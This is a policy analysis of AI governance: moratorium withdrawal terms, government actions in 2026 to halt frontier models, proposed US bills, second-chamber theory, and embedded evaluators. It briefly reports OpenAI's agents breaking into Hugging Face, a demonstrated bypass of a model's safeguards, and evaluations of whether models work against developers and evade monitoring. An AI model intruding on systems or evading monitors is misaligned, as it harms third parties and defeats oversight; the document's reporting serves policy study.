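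A government that loses this argument can leave most treaties. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to restrict missile defences for an unlimited period, and the United States withdrew in 2002. MIRI's agreement also allows withdrawal, with 12 months' notice. But during those 12 months, the departing state has to give up or disable every cluster above the 16-chip limit, along with its advanced chip-making equipment. If it tries to build superintelligence afterwards, other states may still sabotage or bomb its data centres. A government that followed these rules would still be unable to train a large model after leaving, so it could not escape the veto by withdrawing.

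The United States and China couldn't be forced to follow the rules, though, so the withdrawal terms would be less effective against them than against countries whose departure would matter less. If either announced it was leaving and kept its chips, the other could respond only with sanctions, sabotage or an attack on a nuclear-armed state. Scher and colleagues concede that sanctions didn't stop North Korea after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

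The record of earlier treaties is only mildly reassuring. Finke notes that no member has ever used the exit clause of the Biological Weapons Convention or of the ozone agreements, and that only North Korea has used the one in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Those agreements have close to 200 members each and can survive a departure. An AI moratorium run by two governments would be much more like the missile-defence treaty, which had two parties and ended when one left.

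Whether the moratorium becomes permanent or collapses depends mostly on enforcement. A single veto could make it permanent if members can enforce the agreement against a great power, but otherwise a single departure could destroy it. Scher and colleagues mention stronger measures, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut off each other's chips. These would make it harder to leave the agreement, even if the ban were a mistake, and a government might use the switch in an unrelated dispute.

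Notice periods for withdrawal involve a similar choice. MIRI's 12 months give the other members time to disarm a departing state. Miotti's treaty sets six months. Finke proposes four, because the fastest-built frontier data centre so far took about that long, and members should be able to leave before an outsider overtakes them. Finke would drop the withdrawal clause entirely if no outside state could realistically develop frontier AI. But a government that can't leave openly is more likely to cheat.

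Raising the limit in steps would reduce the fear that the moratorium will never end, without making it easier for a government to leave. Two governments that would never agree to end a moratorium might still agree to triple the limit to 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and study the resulting models. If those models behaved badly, the director-general could restore the old limit at once. Under MIRI's voting rules, however, the restored limit would last only 30 days unless both governments agreed to keep it, and by then one of them might depend on the new models.

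## Can governments block a model now, and what powers are proposed?

In June 2026, the US government used a rule meant for exports to force a frontier model off the market. Later that month, it delayed another company's model just by asking. The councils and agencies proposed in the moratorium drafts don't exist yet, and Congress has never passed a law for stopping AI models, so officials used the powers and influence they already had. Most current proposals would replace this ad hoc approach with a set procedure, but they differ on who should run it.

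### Two interventions in June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. It also gave Claude Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards lifted, to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure companies. In Fable 5, classifiers (programs that screen requests) diverted questions about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, including those who worked for the company.

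The department has not published the order or said which law it is based on, so Perez relies mainly on Anthropic's description. Anthropic called it an export-control directive that cited national-security authorities. Such a directive can apply to people inside the United States because American rules have long treated giving controlled technology to a foreigner as an export, even if nothing crosses a border. Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were foreign, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

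The government said it acted because somebody had demonstrated a way around the safeguards, but it disclosed no specific national-security finding. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and already known, that other public models had comparable abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. In the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*, Muhammad Amir treats the episode as evidence that AI capability has spread too widely for a halt to work. If Anthropic was right about the other models, the order did little for security, because an attacker could have switched to a rival's product. But that claim comes from the company under the order, and the government published nothing that would let outsiders check it.

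Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocked the demonstrated method. The government loosened the restrictions on Mythos on 26 June, access returned on 30 June, and Anthropic relaunched Fable 5 worldwide the next day. The stop lasted about 18 days. Perez points out that the reopening came in stages and depended on evidence, two features that existing rules on stopping AI almost entirely omit.

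Export control is still an awkward way to block a model. It shut the models down completely only because Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality. A company that could do so could have kept serving Americans, and its US staff who were citizens could have kept using the model to build the next one. Companies also have few ways to object, because the main export-control statute, passed in 2018, exempts most decisions under it from the ordinary rules on court review of agencies.

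The administration asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 over cybersecurity concerns but did not order it to. According to Perez, the administration's leverage came from voluntary agreements that began in August 2024, when OpenAI and Anthropic signed memoranda with the government body now called CAISI. OpenAI complied under protest, staggered the release, and made the model public in early July.

A request like this is quick and flexible, but it leaves the company with no formal decision to appeal. Nobody has to publish reasons or say what would end the delay, and a company that depends on the government's goodwill may not feel free to refuse. The June request may also have begun a regular practice. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for federal legislation, claims that the administration is now "regularly preventing" frontier releases on criteria it has not specified.

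### What the law allows now

About a week before the directive to Anthropic, President Trump signed Executive Order 14,409, on AI innovation and security. The order recognises the risks of frontier models and AI agents, but section 3(c) says that nothing in that section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing new models. This doesn't forbid the government from stopping a model under another law, so the order and the directive don't formally conflict. But the order, the government's main statement on frontier AI, gave it no basis for the directive. The order's one firm instruction about enforcement directs the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, which applies after the damage has occurred.

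Perez argues that US law has not settled who may halt an AI system, what evidence would justify it, whose knowledge should count, or what happens if the stop fails. The government did stop one model within three days of its release and delay another, but it was partly luck that the export rule fitted. The tools it used in June would have been useless in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face itself stopped the intrusion without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI took four days to trace it to its own agents. Until then, no official could have known which company to send an order to.

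For this reason Perez thinks the idea of a "kill switch", a term in the title of a bill introduced in Congress in July, is misleading. He would require operators to keep a working means of stopping an agent at every point where somebody could halt it. He would also give the government emergency authority over infrastructure, and give regulators and independent evaluators an enforceable right to the evidence. Authority over infrastructure would have helped most in July, because an official could have ordered a cloud provider to cut off the attacking machines before anyone knew whose they were.

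The European Commission has a clearer power. Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, which it has been able to enforce since 2 August 2026, it can require the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict access to the model in the EU market, withdraw it or recall it. The Act calls this a request, but a provider that ignores it risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is larger. The Commission's AI Office may first hold talks with the provider, and the Commission can make any promises the provider makes in those talks binding. EU courts can review the result.

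Article 93 lets the Commission act against a model but does not require developers to get its approval before release. It sets no time limit on a restriction and no procedure for lifting one. Its reach is mostly commercial, since a company that lost access to the European market could keep training the model, using it in its American offices and selling it elsewhere.

American states have chosen to require disclosure from AI developers. Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026) summarises the three main laws. California's SB 53 makes developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue publish how they manage catastrophic risks. It also requires incident reports and protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has similar requirements and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial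 Services. In 2028, Illinois will become the first state to require annual independent audits of whether developers follow their own safeguards.

None of the three laws lets an official block a model's release or shut it down. California came closest in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of a model. The governor vetoed it. Today, a state regulator who reads an alarming incident report can ask questions and perhaps seek a penalty, but cannot order the developer to take the model offline.

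### Approval before release

The strictest proposals copy how governments regulate medicines. A drug company may not sell a new drug until a regulator has accepted its evidence that the drug is safe and effective, even if the decision is late.

Quartz (2026) reports that Amodei compared AI to cars, aircraft and pharmaceuticals when he called for binding regulation in June. The United States regulates these three quite differently. A carmaker certifies its own vehicles, and the regulator can order a recall afterwards. An aircraft design needs the regulator's certificate, though the manufacturer's employees do much of the checking on the regulator's behalf. Only a drug must go through trials and then wait for the regulator itself to judge the results.

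One problem with applying the medicines model to AI is that a frontier model has no list of stated uses. A regulator approves a drug for a stated use, such as lowering blood pressure, and can ask whether it does those patients more good than harm. An AI regulator would have to test for specific dangers, such as help with biological weapons, and accept that it can't weigh everything else. It would also have to decide whether each update counts as a new product, since developers change their models far more often than drug companies change a drug.

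Representative Pramila Jayapal's framework for a National AI Charter Act would require AI companies to hold federal charters and renew them every ten years, according to Broadband Breakfast. The government would test the riskiest systems in its own isolated facilities before companies could release them, and its inspectors could shut a system down in an emergency. Congress would have to approve the charter of any company valued at $1 billion or more. That threshold would cover many start-ups that have nothing close to a frontier model, and a vote in Congress on each company would invite lobbying over matters unrelated to safety.

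Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that on 10 June Amodei asked for the government to have the power to block dangerous models. Two days later, the government blocked his company's models. Anthropic still said that the government should be able to stop unsafe deployments through a "statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

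Under the system described in Amodei's November essay, government agencies, or outside organisations they license, would test every frontier model for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and other areas of national security. They would also test the company's defences against theft by attacking them. According to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary, the government could block a model's training and internal use as well as its release if the risk was unacceptable, subject to a defined administrative process. This goes much further than the June directive. But Amodei hasn't said how much risk is unacceptable, how long the tests may take, or who would hear an appeal.

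thezvi supports compulsory testing but doubts that it would have "teeth". The big developers already test their models and bring in outsiders, so a legal duty to test changes little unless somebody must act on a bad result. He has a similar worry about written risk assessments. Anthropic produced one safety framework to comply with SB 53 and kept another as its actual policy, and a less scrupulous company could satisfy the law with paperwork alone.

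### Licensed verifiers and a reserve power

The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced on 23 July 2026, leaves most of the assessment of developers to private organisations. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, describes three tiers. Any developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP must publish a report on the model and tell the Commerce Department about serious incidents. A "large" developer must also publish a safety framework and hire an auditor to check that it follows the framework. A "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion of revenue and at least $10 billion of development spending over three years, must hire a verifier licensed by the department. The verifier sees the company's records and judges whether its safety practices are good enough. Every six months, it reports to the company and the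 government simultaneously.

According to King, the verifier can't block anything. That power belongs to the Secretary of Commerce, who may suspend a model's development or deployment if it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A company could therefore receive a failing report and keep going with inadequate safeguards, as long as the risk fell short of that threshold. Trahan's revisions of 19 November would partly address this by letting federal officials order a developer to correct inadequate safeguards.

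The bill's prospects are poor in its present form. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and said the package could reach a floor vote in December. Instead, Trahan has been rewriting the bill and may go ahead without him, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The main dispute is over state law. The July text would bar states from adding their own requirements on transparency, audits and incident reporting. Trahan's version would let stronger state laws survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). At the end of November she had published a summary but no full text. The bill will lapse if it hasn't passed by the time the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027, so supporters will probably have to start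 again.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) wants the government to do the examining itself, at least at first, and to have the power to issue emergency orders. Only senior officials in posts named by law could issue one. An order could halt training, internal use or release, or recall a model already in service. It would take effect at once and lapse after 72 hours unless the government had asked a court to extend it. In that case it would stay in force while the court ruled on a fast schedule, but would lapse if no ruling came within a fixed period. To uphold the order, the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm, and either side could appeal.

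Under ARI's rules, the June directive, issued on Friday 12 June, would have expired on Monday 15 June unless the government had gone to court, where it would have had to produce the evidence it never published. The government might still have won, because "substantial evidence" in American administrative law usually means only as much evidence as a reasonable person could accept as adequate. But Anthropic could have argued before a judge that other models had the same weakness.

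ARI's limits apply only to emergencies. In ordinary cases, each developer's published framework would have to state the conditions for stopping. If the government and the developer disagree about whether a safeguard is adequate, ARI would halt the work until they settle the dispute, but it sets no deadline for doing so. A routine disagreement could therefore stop a model for much longer than an emergency order, without any court review. Congress could fix this by applying the same court timetable to routine disputes and emergency orders.

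| Proposal | Who can block | Test | Deadline | Appeal | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicines model | A regulator, by withholding approval | Developer proves that the product is safe enough | A late decision keeps the product off the market | Courts | A model for legislation |
| Amodei's plan | Government, after tests by agencies or licensed bodies | Unacceptable risk | Not specified | A "defined administrative process" | Principles for a future bill |
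| FRONTIER Act, July text | Secretary of Commerce | Imminent catastrophic risk | Verifiers report every six months | At least an ordinary lawsuit | In House committees; Trahan is rewriting it |
| ARI's emergency order | Named senior officials, then a court | Substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm | 72 hours, unless the government goes to court | Ordinary appeals | A blueprint |
| AI Overwatch Act, January text | Congress, by joint resolution | None: a political judgement | 30 days | The president's veto | A revised version is in the draft defence bill |

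### A veto for Congress

The AI Overwatch Act deals with AI chip exports, but it is the best current example of a legislature seeking to veto individual executive decisions. In late 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Representative Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, responded with the bill, which is modelled on Congress's review of large arms sales, as described in Newsmax's *GOP Rift* (2026). His committee passed it 42 to 2 in January 2026.

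Under that version, the administration would have to notify Congress before licensing sales of advanced chips to a country of concern, such as China or Russia. The House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking committees would have 30 days to review the licence, and Congress could block it with a joint resolution. MS NOW's *Bucking Trump, House committee OKs bill to check sales of AI chips* reports that the bill would also have revoked existing licences and banned such sales until the administration produced a national security strategy for AI exports.

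A joint resolution needs a majority in both houses and the president's signature. The president will normally veto it, because his administration has just decided to grant the licence, and Congress then needs two-thirds of each house to override him. In the Congress that meets in January, Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Even if they all voted together, they would need up to 31 more representatives and 11 more senators to override a veto. In 2019 Trump vetoed resolutions that Congress had passed against arms sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and the Senate failed to override him.

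The bill's review would therefore work as a 30-day suspensive veto. Congress could delay a sale and embarrass the administration, but could seldom stop the sale. Its power is limited because the Supreme Court ruled in 1983, in *INS v. Chadha*, that the Constitution bars Congress from cancelling an executive decision by a vote that bypasses the president.

Congress can avoid this problem by changing what happens when it doesn't act. In *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, the Institute for Law & AI proposes that Congress ban certain sensitive uses of AI by the government itself. To make an exception, the president would have to submit a detailed plan naming the system, its safeguards and its authorised users, and Congress would have to pass a law approving it. If Congress did nothing, the use would stay banned, whereas Mast's bill lets a decision through unless Congress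 votes to block it. Under the Senate's current rules, 41 senators could then stop a deployment even if the president and the rest of Congress supported it.

The activist Laura Loomer attacked Mast's bill for giving Congress a veto, and warned that a Democratic House might "greenlight" chip sales to China. Mast called her criticisms Nvidia's lobbying talking points. She was right that the bill would have given Congress a veto, which was its purpose. But she was wrong that the House could have approved sales, because the bill only let Congress block licences, not grant ones the president had refused.

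The bill has since changed. Lau and colleagues described the November draft as a permanent ban, but Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, describes a ban of at least 18 months on selling China Blackwell chips, which are newer than the H200. The Senate put a version into its annual defence bill, and in November a scandal over Nvidia's chief executive and a suspected Chinese agent gave the chip bills new momentum. On 3 December, according to Eastland, the last committee chairman whose consent was needed agreed to include the measure in the final defence bill. The measure is not yet law, though Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

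Neither account mentions the 30-day review, so the legislative veto may have been dropped. If so, Congress made a sensible exchange, because a ban written into law needs the president's signature only once, while each veto of a licence needs that signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses. Tiahrt (2026), in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, wants the chip measures removed from the defence bill because he expects them to harm the American chip industry.

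### Objections to a blocking power

Critics of Amodei's plan doubt that the testers would be independent. Hot Air argues that the AI safety field is tied to Anthropic through shared funders, friendships and even marriages, so outside evaluators would in effect be Anthropic's associates, with power over its rivals. The article points to these connections without giving examples of biased work, but a regulator should still take them seriously. The FRONTIER Act requires a verifier to be independent of the client it assesses, which would not stop somebody with a stake in Anthropic from assessing OpenAI. The rule needs to require independence from the client's competitors too.

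The developer's right to choose its own verifier is a more ordinary route to capture. King expects competition to reward good verifiers, because no developer wants one with a reputation for being slow or incompetent, and the Commerce Department can revoke the licence of one that does poor work. But a developer may also prefer a verifier that is quick and rarely finds anything wrong. ARI proposes that the government do all the examinations until a healthy market exists. After that, each developer would have two verifiers for each type of risk, one it chose and one the government assigned. The regulator could then compare their reports to see which verifiers were too lenient.

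Government examiners could be slow. The Institute for Security and Technology, in comments on OpenAI's plan for compulsory evaluation by CAISI, warns that the requirement's strength would depend on CAISI's capacity, because developers may release a model if its evaluation is late. It also notes that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents, officials had still not settled which incidents count. Suppose CAISI can evaluate six models a year and developers submit ten. Under OpenAI's plan, the other four could be released without a full evaluation, but if models needed approval before release, as medicines do, those four would wait until the next year and the queue would grow by four each year. More staff would solve both problems, and an earlier draft of the FRONTIER Act would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI, but the bill as introduced leaves CAISI out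 of its system of verifiers.

Regulation might also protect the companies that are already ahead. Defenders usually reply that the proposals exempt newcomers, but exemptions can leave gaps. King notes that a company could spend well over $10 billion on research before it earns anything. It would then fall outside both the FRONTIER Act's top tier, which requires high revenue as well as high spending, and its middle tier, which requires more than $50 million of revenue. A start-up with $12 billion of investment and no customers could train the world's most capable model without even having to publish a safety framework. King proposes that either high revenue or high spending should be enough to put a company in the top tier. ARI's simpler threshold covers anyone who trains a model above 10²⁶ FLOP and has spent $100 million on training in the past year.

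King also criticises the bill for letting officials raise its 10²⁶ FLOP threshold but never lower it, so the law would gradually stop covering dangerous models as training became more efficient.

Political misuse is the hardest danger to address through drafting. An official who can halt a model for "unacceptable risk" can do great damage to a company that has offended the president. Published criteria, named officials and review by a judge within days all make this harder, and none of them existed in June. Opponents can reply that judges tend to defer to the government when it invokes national security, and that even three days off the market could be costly if a rival launches that week. But blocking all legislation wouldn't protect companies from political pressure either, because the administration intervened twice without legislation.

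Unless a new statute barred these methods, the government could still use export controls against a model, or ask a company for a delay while reminding it that the government could order one. None of these proposals would have changed OpenAI's delay, because a company that agrees to wait never triggers the right to a hearing. Congress could require officials to put every request for a delay in writing and report it to a court or committee within days, and could make the request expire on the same timetable as a formal order.

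## What does a second review body add?

Most proposals for government control of AI would have an official reconsider a decision a company has already made. Many countries have long required a similar second decision by dividing their parliaments into two chambers. The arguments about when a second chamber is worth having apply quite well to a company's decision to train or release a model.

### The case for deciding twice

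A second body may know things that the company doesn't. Engineers who have spent a year on a model know it best, but they may never have worked in a hospital or a power station, and could miss a danger that someone from either would see. A second body can also represent people outside the company. Directors answer mainly to shareholders, who gain from an early release, but most of the people a disaster would hurt own no shares.

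Having to persuade outsiders also forces the company to state its reasons. Executives who all want to launch can agree quickly without writing down why they think the model is safe. Outsiders will ask for a written explanation, which they can later compare with what happened.

Finally, the time between two decisions lets tempers cool. In *Timing Rules and Legal Institutions* (2007), the legal scholars Jacob Gersen and Eric Posner argue that when a law takes effect can matter as much as its content, because timing determines who benefits and who loses. A compulsory delay can therefore discourage people who want a quick gain, without anyone having to rule on whether their proposal is good. But this is an argument for delay rather than for a second body, since Anthropic's 14-day wait lets tempers cool without one.

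A less obvious benefit of a second body is that it weakens whoever sets the agenda, as the law professor Saul Levmore pointed out in *Bicameralism* (1992). Suppose three directors must choose between releasing a model, restricting it to a few customers and holding it back. Ann prefers them in that order. Ben's order is restrict, hold, release, and Cara's is hold, release, restrict. Two of the three prefer releasing to restricting, two prefer restricting to holding, and two prefer holding to releasing, so the order of the votes decides the outcome. A chair who wants a release can put restricting against holding first, and then restricting, the winner, will lose to releasing. A chair who wants to hold the model back can put releasing against restricting first, and then releasing, the winner, will lose to holding.

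A second body with its own chair may vote on the options in a different order and reach a different result, which blocks the release. If a majority prefers one option to each of the others, that option wins in both bodies regardless of the order. So a second body can help even if its members have the same preferences as the first body's, as long as someone else chairs it.

In *Bicameralism and the Separation of Powers* (2012), the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron stresses that a second chamber should be independent of the government, which in countries like Britain usually controls the lower house. A company's management has a similar advantage over its board, since it decides what the directors hear and when. On Waldron's reasoning, a reviewer whom management cannot choose or deny information may be more valuable than a better-qualified one without that independence.

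### Why a copy adds little

*Veto Players* (2002), by George Tsebelis, defines a veto player as anyone whose agreement is needed for a change. It shows that adding a veto player never makes change easier and sometimes makes no difference.

If a company's safety rule has a strictness of 3 out of 10, and each review body accepts any change that brings the rule closer to its own ideal, a board whose ideal is 6 will accept anything between 3 and 9. If a committee whose ideal is 4 must also agree, the range of possible changes shrinks to between 3 and 5, because the committee will accept nothing outside it. Adding a third body with an ideal of 5 would change nothing, because it accepts anything between 3 and 7, which includes everything the other two could agree on. Tsebelis calls this absorption. A copy of the board would also change nothing, but a body with an ideal of 2 would block every attempt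 to tighten the rule.

A second body with a veto blocks good changes as readily as bad ones. For AI, its effect depends largely on which decision needs its consent. If a company needs that consent to release a model, release becomes harder. But if a company can halt a training run only when both its board and a safety committee agree, the committee makes halting harder, however cautious its members are.

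Tsebelis's model leaves out mistakes. Two bodies that want the same thing may still notice different errors in the same safety report, though probably not if their members have the same training and read the same summary.

### Four procedures from Britain, Belgium and the European Union

The House of Lords, Britain's unelected upper house, could block bills outright until 1911. The Parliament Acts of 1911 and 1949 reduced this to a suspensive veto over most bills that start in the elected House of Commons. The Lords can use this veto by rejecting a bill, insisting on amendments that the Commons won't accept, or failing to pass the bill before the parliamentary session ends. The Commons may then pass the same bill in the next session. If the Lords refuse again, the bill can become law without their consent, as long as at least a year has passed between the bill's second reading (its first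 main debate) in the Commons in the first session and its final passage there in the second. The Commons must also send the bill to the Lords at least a month before each session ends.

The Lords can delay bills that deal only with taxes and spending for one month. They keep an absolute veto over any bill to extend a parliament beyond five years, which stops a government from using its majority to avoid an election. Between 1914 and 2004, governments used the Parliament Acts to pass seven laws without the Lords' consent. For other bills, the Lords' delay can last less than a year, because the year starts with the Commons debate. The Lords first rejected the War Crimes Bill in June 1990, and it became law in May 1991.

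Belgium's alarm bell procedure protects a language group that would lose an ordinary vote. Members of the federal parliament belong to a Dutch-speaking or a French-speaking group. Under Article 54 of the constitution, three-quarters of either group in a chamber can sign a reasoned motion declaring that a bill could seriously damage relations between the communities. They must do this between the committee's report on the bill and the final vote. Parliament then suspends the bill and sends the motion to the cabinet, which has equal numbers of Dutch and French speakers, apart perhaps from the prime minister. The cabinet has 30 days to give a reasoned opinion, and the chamber then votes on that opinion or on an amended bill. A group can use the procedure only once for each bill, and cannot use it against budgets or laws that already need a special majority.

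French-speaking members of parliament used Belgium's alarm bell procedure in 2010 against a bill to split the electoral district around Brussels. The government had just resigned, and the bill lapsed when parliament was dissolved. The parties split the district by agreement two years later.

A single government can trigger the European Union's emergency brake. The brake applies to certain directives (laws that member states must write into their own systems) on criminal procedure and the definition of serious crimes, under Articles 82 and 83 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. A government that thinks a draft would affect fundamental aspects of its criminal justice system can send the draft to the European Council, where national leaders meet, which stops the legislative process. If the leaders reach consensus within four months, they send the draft back and the process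 resumes. If they don't, at least nine countries can go ahead with the draft among themselves without the usual permission. No government is well known to have formally used the brake. It probably matters most in negotiations, since ministers will soften a draft if they think a colleague might stop it.

The EU's yellow card is much weaker. National parliaments have eight weeks to object that a draft law deals with something member states could handle better themselves. Each of the 27 parliaments has two votes, split between its chambers if it has two, for a total of 54. If objections reach a third of the votes, or 18, the European Commission must review its draft. For drafts on police and criminal justice cooperation, the threshold is a quarter, or 14. The Commission may keep, amend or withdraw the draft, but must give reasons. If objections to an ordinary draft law reach a majority of the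 votes and the Commission keeps it, the European Parliament or 55 percent of the governments can reject it early.

National parliaments reached the yellow-card threshold three times between 2012 and 2016. The Commission withdrew one of the proposals, on the right to strike, but denied that the objection was correct. It kept the other two, for a European public prosecutor and for new rules on workers posted abroad, and both became law in some form.

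| Procedure | Who can invoke it | How long it lasts | What happens by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| House of Lords | A majority of the Lords, or the Lords by not passing the bill | About a year; one month for money bills | The bill dies unless the Commons passes it again |
| Belgian alarm bell | Three-quarters of a language group in one chamber | 30 days for the cabinet's opinion | The bill stays suspended until the cabinet responds; then the chamber decides |
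| EU emergency brake | One government | Up to four months | The draft stays stopped for the EU as a whole; nine countries may go ahead |
| EU yellow card | A third of national parliaments' votes, or a quarter for some drafts | Eight weeks to object; no set time for the review | The Commission decides |

The brake gives one government more power than national parliaments get from 18 votes. This can work because the same governments negotiate every week, and a government that used the brake carelessly would soon need favours from those it had annoyed. A member of an AI review panel who expected to serve only once would have less reason for restraint.

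### Boards that can say no

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is the closest thing in the industry to a second review body with an absolute veto. It is a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which appoints its members. The foundation is the non-profit that controls the company. In October 2025, OpenAI agreed with California's attorney general that the committee could require safety measures and halt a release that the company's own risk thresholds would allow.

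When OpenAI restructured that month, every member of the committee except its chairman, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, also sat on the company board that the committee was supposed to check. Kolter told the Associated Press soon afterwards that the committee could ask for releases to be delayed, but declined to say whether it had ever stopped one. Its veto also applies to releases, whereas the pauses OpenAI announced in 2026 mostly concerned training and internal use.

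As Anthropic described it in 2023, its Long-Term Benefit Trust has five trustees who have no financial stake in the company, choose their own successors and can eventually elect a majority of its board. This is much closer to the independence Waldron wants, but the trustees cannot block a model. They would have to elect directors who would do so, and a training run might be over by then. A large enough supermajority of shareholders could also change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The Trust's publicly known decisions are appointments, and it is not known to have stopped a training run or a release.

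### Evaluators inside the company

People who work in the building every day can learn things that trustees and part-time directors can't. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and its finished models. He compared them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks.

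Anthropic has since given six METR researchers work laptops, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic gave up its right to block what METR publishes, though it can ask METR to remove a few kinds of information, such as customer data and details of model architecture. METR can tell readers what kind of information it removed and whether it agreed with the removal. Other evaluators get less. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, carries out narrower reviews and needs Anthropic's permission to publish.

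Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic chose Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay it directly for the work. Accenture is a consultancy with which Anthropic already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that an embedded evaluator should have no other significant business with the same lab. They have a good point, since a consultancy that published a damaging report could lose its other contracts with the lab.

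METR has a better claim to independence, but it has only six people inside a company of about 5,300. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says that large banks have teams of resident examiners backed by decades of practice. He expects the six to spend most of their time keeping up with documents. METR can also only publish, whereas a bank's supervisors can get their agency to order changes.

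METR has already shown that it will publish an unwelcome finding. In May, before it had any researchers inside Anthropic, METR (2026) concluded that one of the company's risk reports did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other things, it criticised a staff survey for having too small a sample and questions that were too coarse. Anthropic released Fable 5 a month later. The review covered part of an earlier report, so the release did not defy it, but METR would have had no power to delay a release that did.

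Altman promised in September that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment. On 16 November, the company signed agreements with four assessors. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the agreements but considers them well short of the promise. Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months. They will test whether training rewarded models for working against their developers and whether monitoring would catch a model that did. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a narrower task than the one it proposed. Transluce, which studies how to evaluate AI, has six weeks to check OpenAI's alignment tests and may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire will analyse what happens inside the models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

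None of them will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, the main job Amodei described. They also have no access to the company's internal chat, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI recently fired regard the agreements as a retreat from Altman's pledge.

Apollo's publication terms at least make concealment visible. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but it cannot request a removal just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can report what it learned from an employee only if it can establish the fact independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can tell readers so. This is a little like the yellow card, in that the company can refuse but cannot keep its refusal secret. Zvi doubts that this is enough, and suggests in a later post that even well-meaning companies find full access burdensome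 because they have trade secrets to protect.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a single page of voluntary commitments. Each company would set up internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives reports from the others and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

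The outside auditor judges whether the controls are "operating as intended", in the wording quoted by The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. Controls can meet that standard without being good enough. For example, a company could intend to read one in a thousand of its agents' actions, do so, and pass the audit. The Accord also doesn't appoint a common auditor or require a particular testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so the companies can choose both.

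A determined board committee could probably hold up a launch until the company fixed a problem, since directors can instruct management. But the Accord doesn't require the company to stop in the meantime, and a company that ignores its committee faces no penalty. The Accord's text does allow that lawmakers might later turn the commitments into law.

The Accord may also have made it easier for OpenAI to promise less. According to thezvi, OpenAI presented its November agreements as fulfilling the Accord and didn't mention Altman's earlier pledge. The agreements are plausibly enough for the kind of outside audit described in the Accord, but not for employee-like access.

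### The standards body linked to Hassabis

The standards body that Hassabis proposed in July would have had more power than any of these. His plan would eventually have made its tests a condition of entering the US market, and it included a way to slow the whole industry if necessary (Constantin, 2026, *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*). He modelled the body on FINRA, which polices American brokers. He also wanted federal oversight (ITPro, *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action*). Hassabis has since stepped down as DeepMind's chief executive to concentrate on questions like these.

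The plan has lost much of that power since July. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) relays a report that the three companies hope to launch the body by early 2027 without government oversight, and that nobody has set out its enforcement powers. FINRA can fine or expel brokers, and brokers who deal with the public generally have to join, because a government regulator and federal law back it. Without that backing, the AI body could not stop a company that disliked a decision from leaving.

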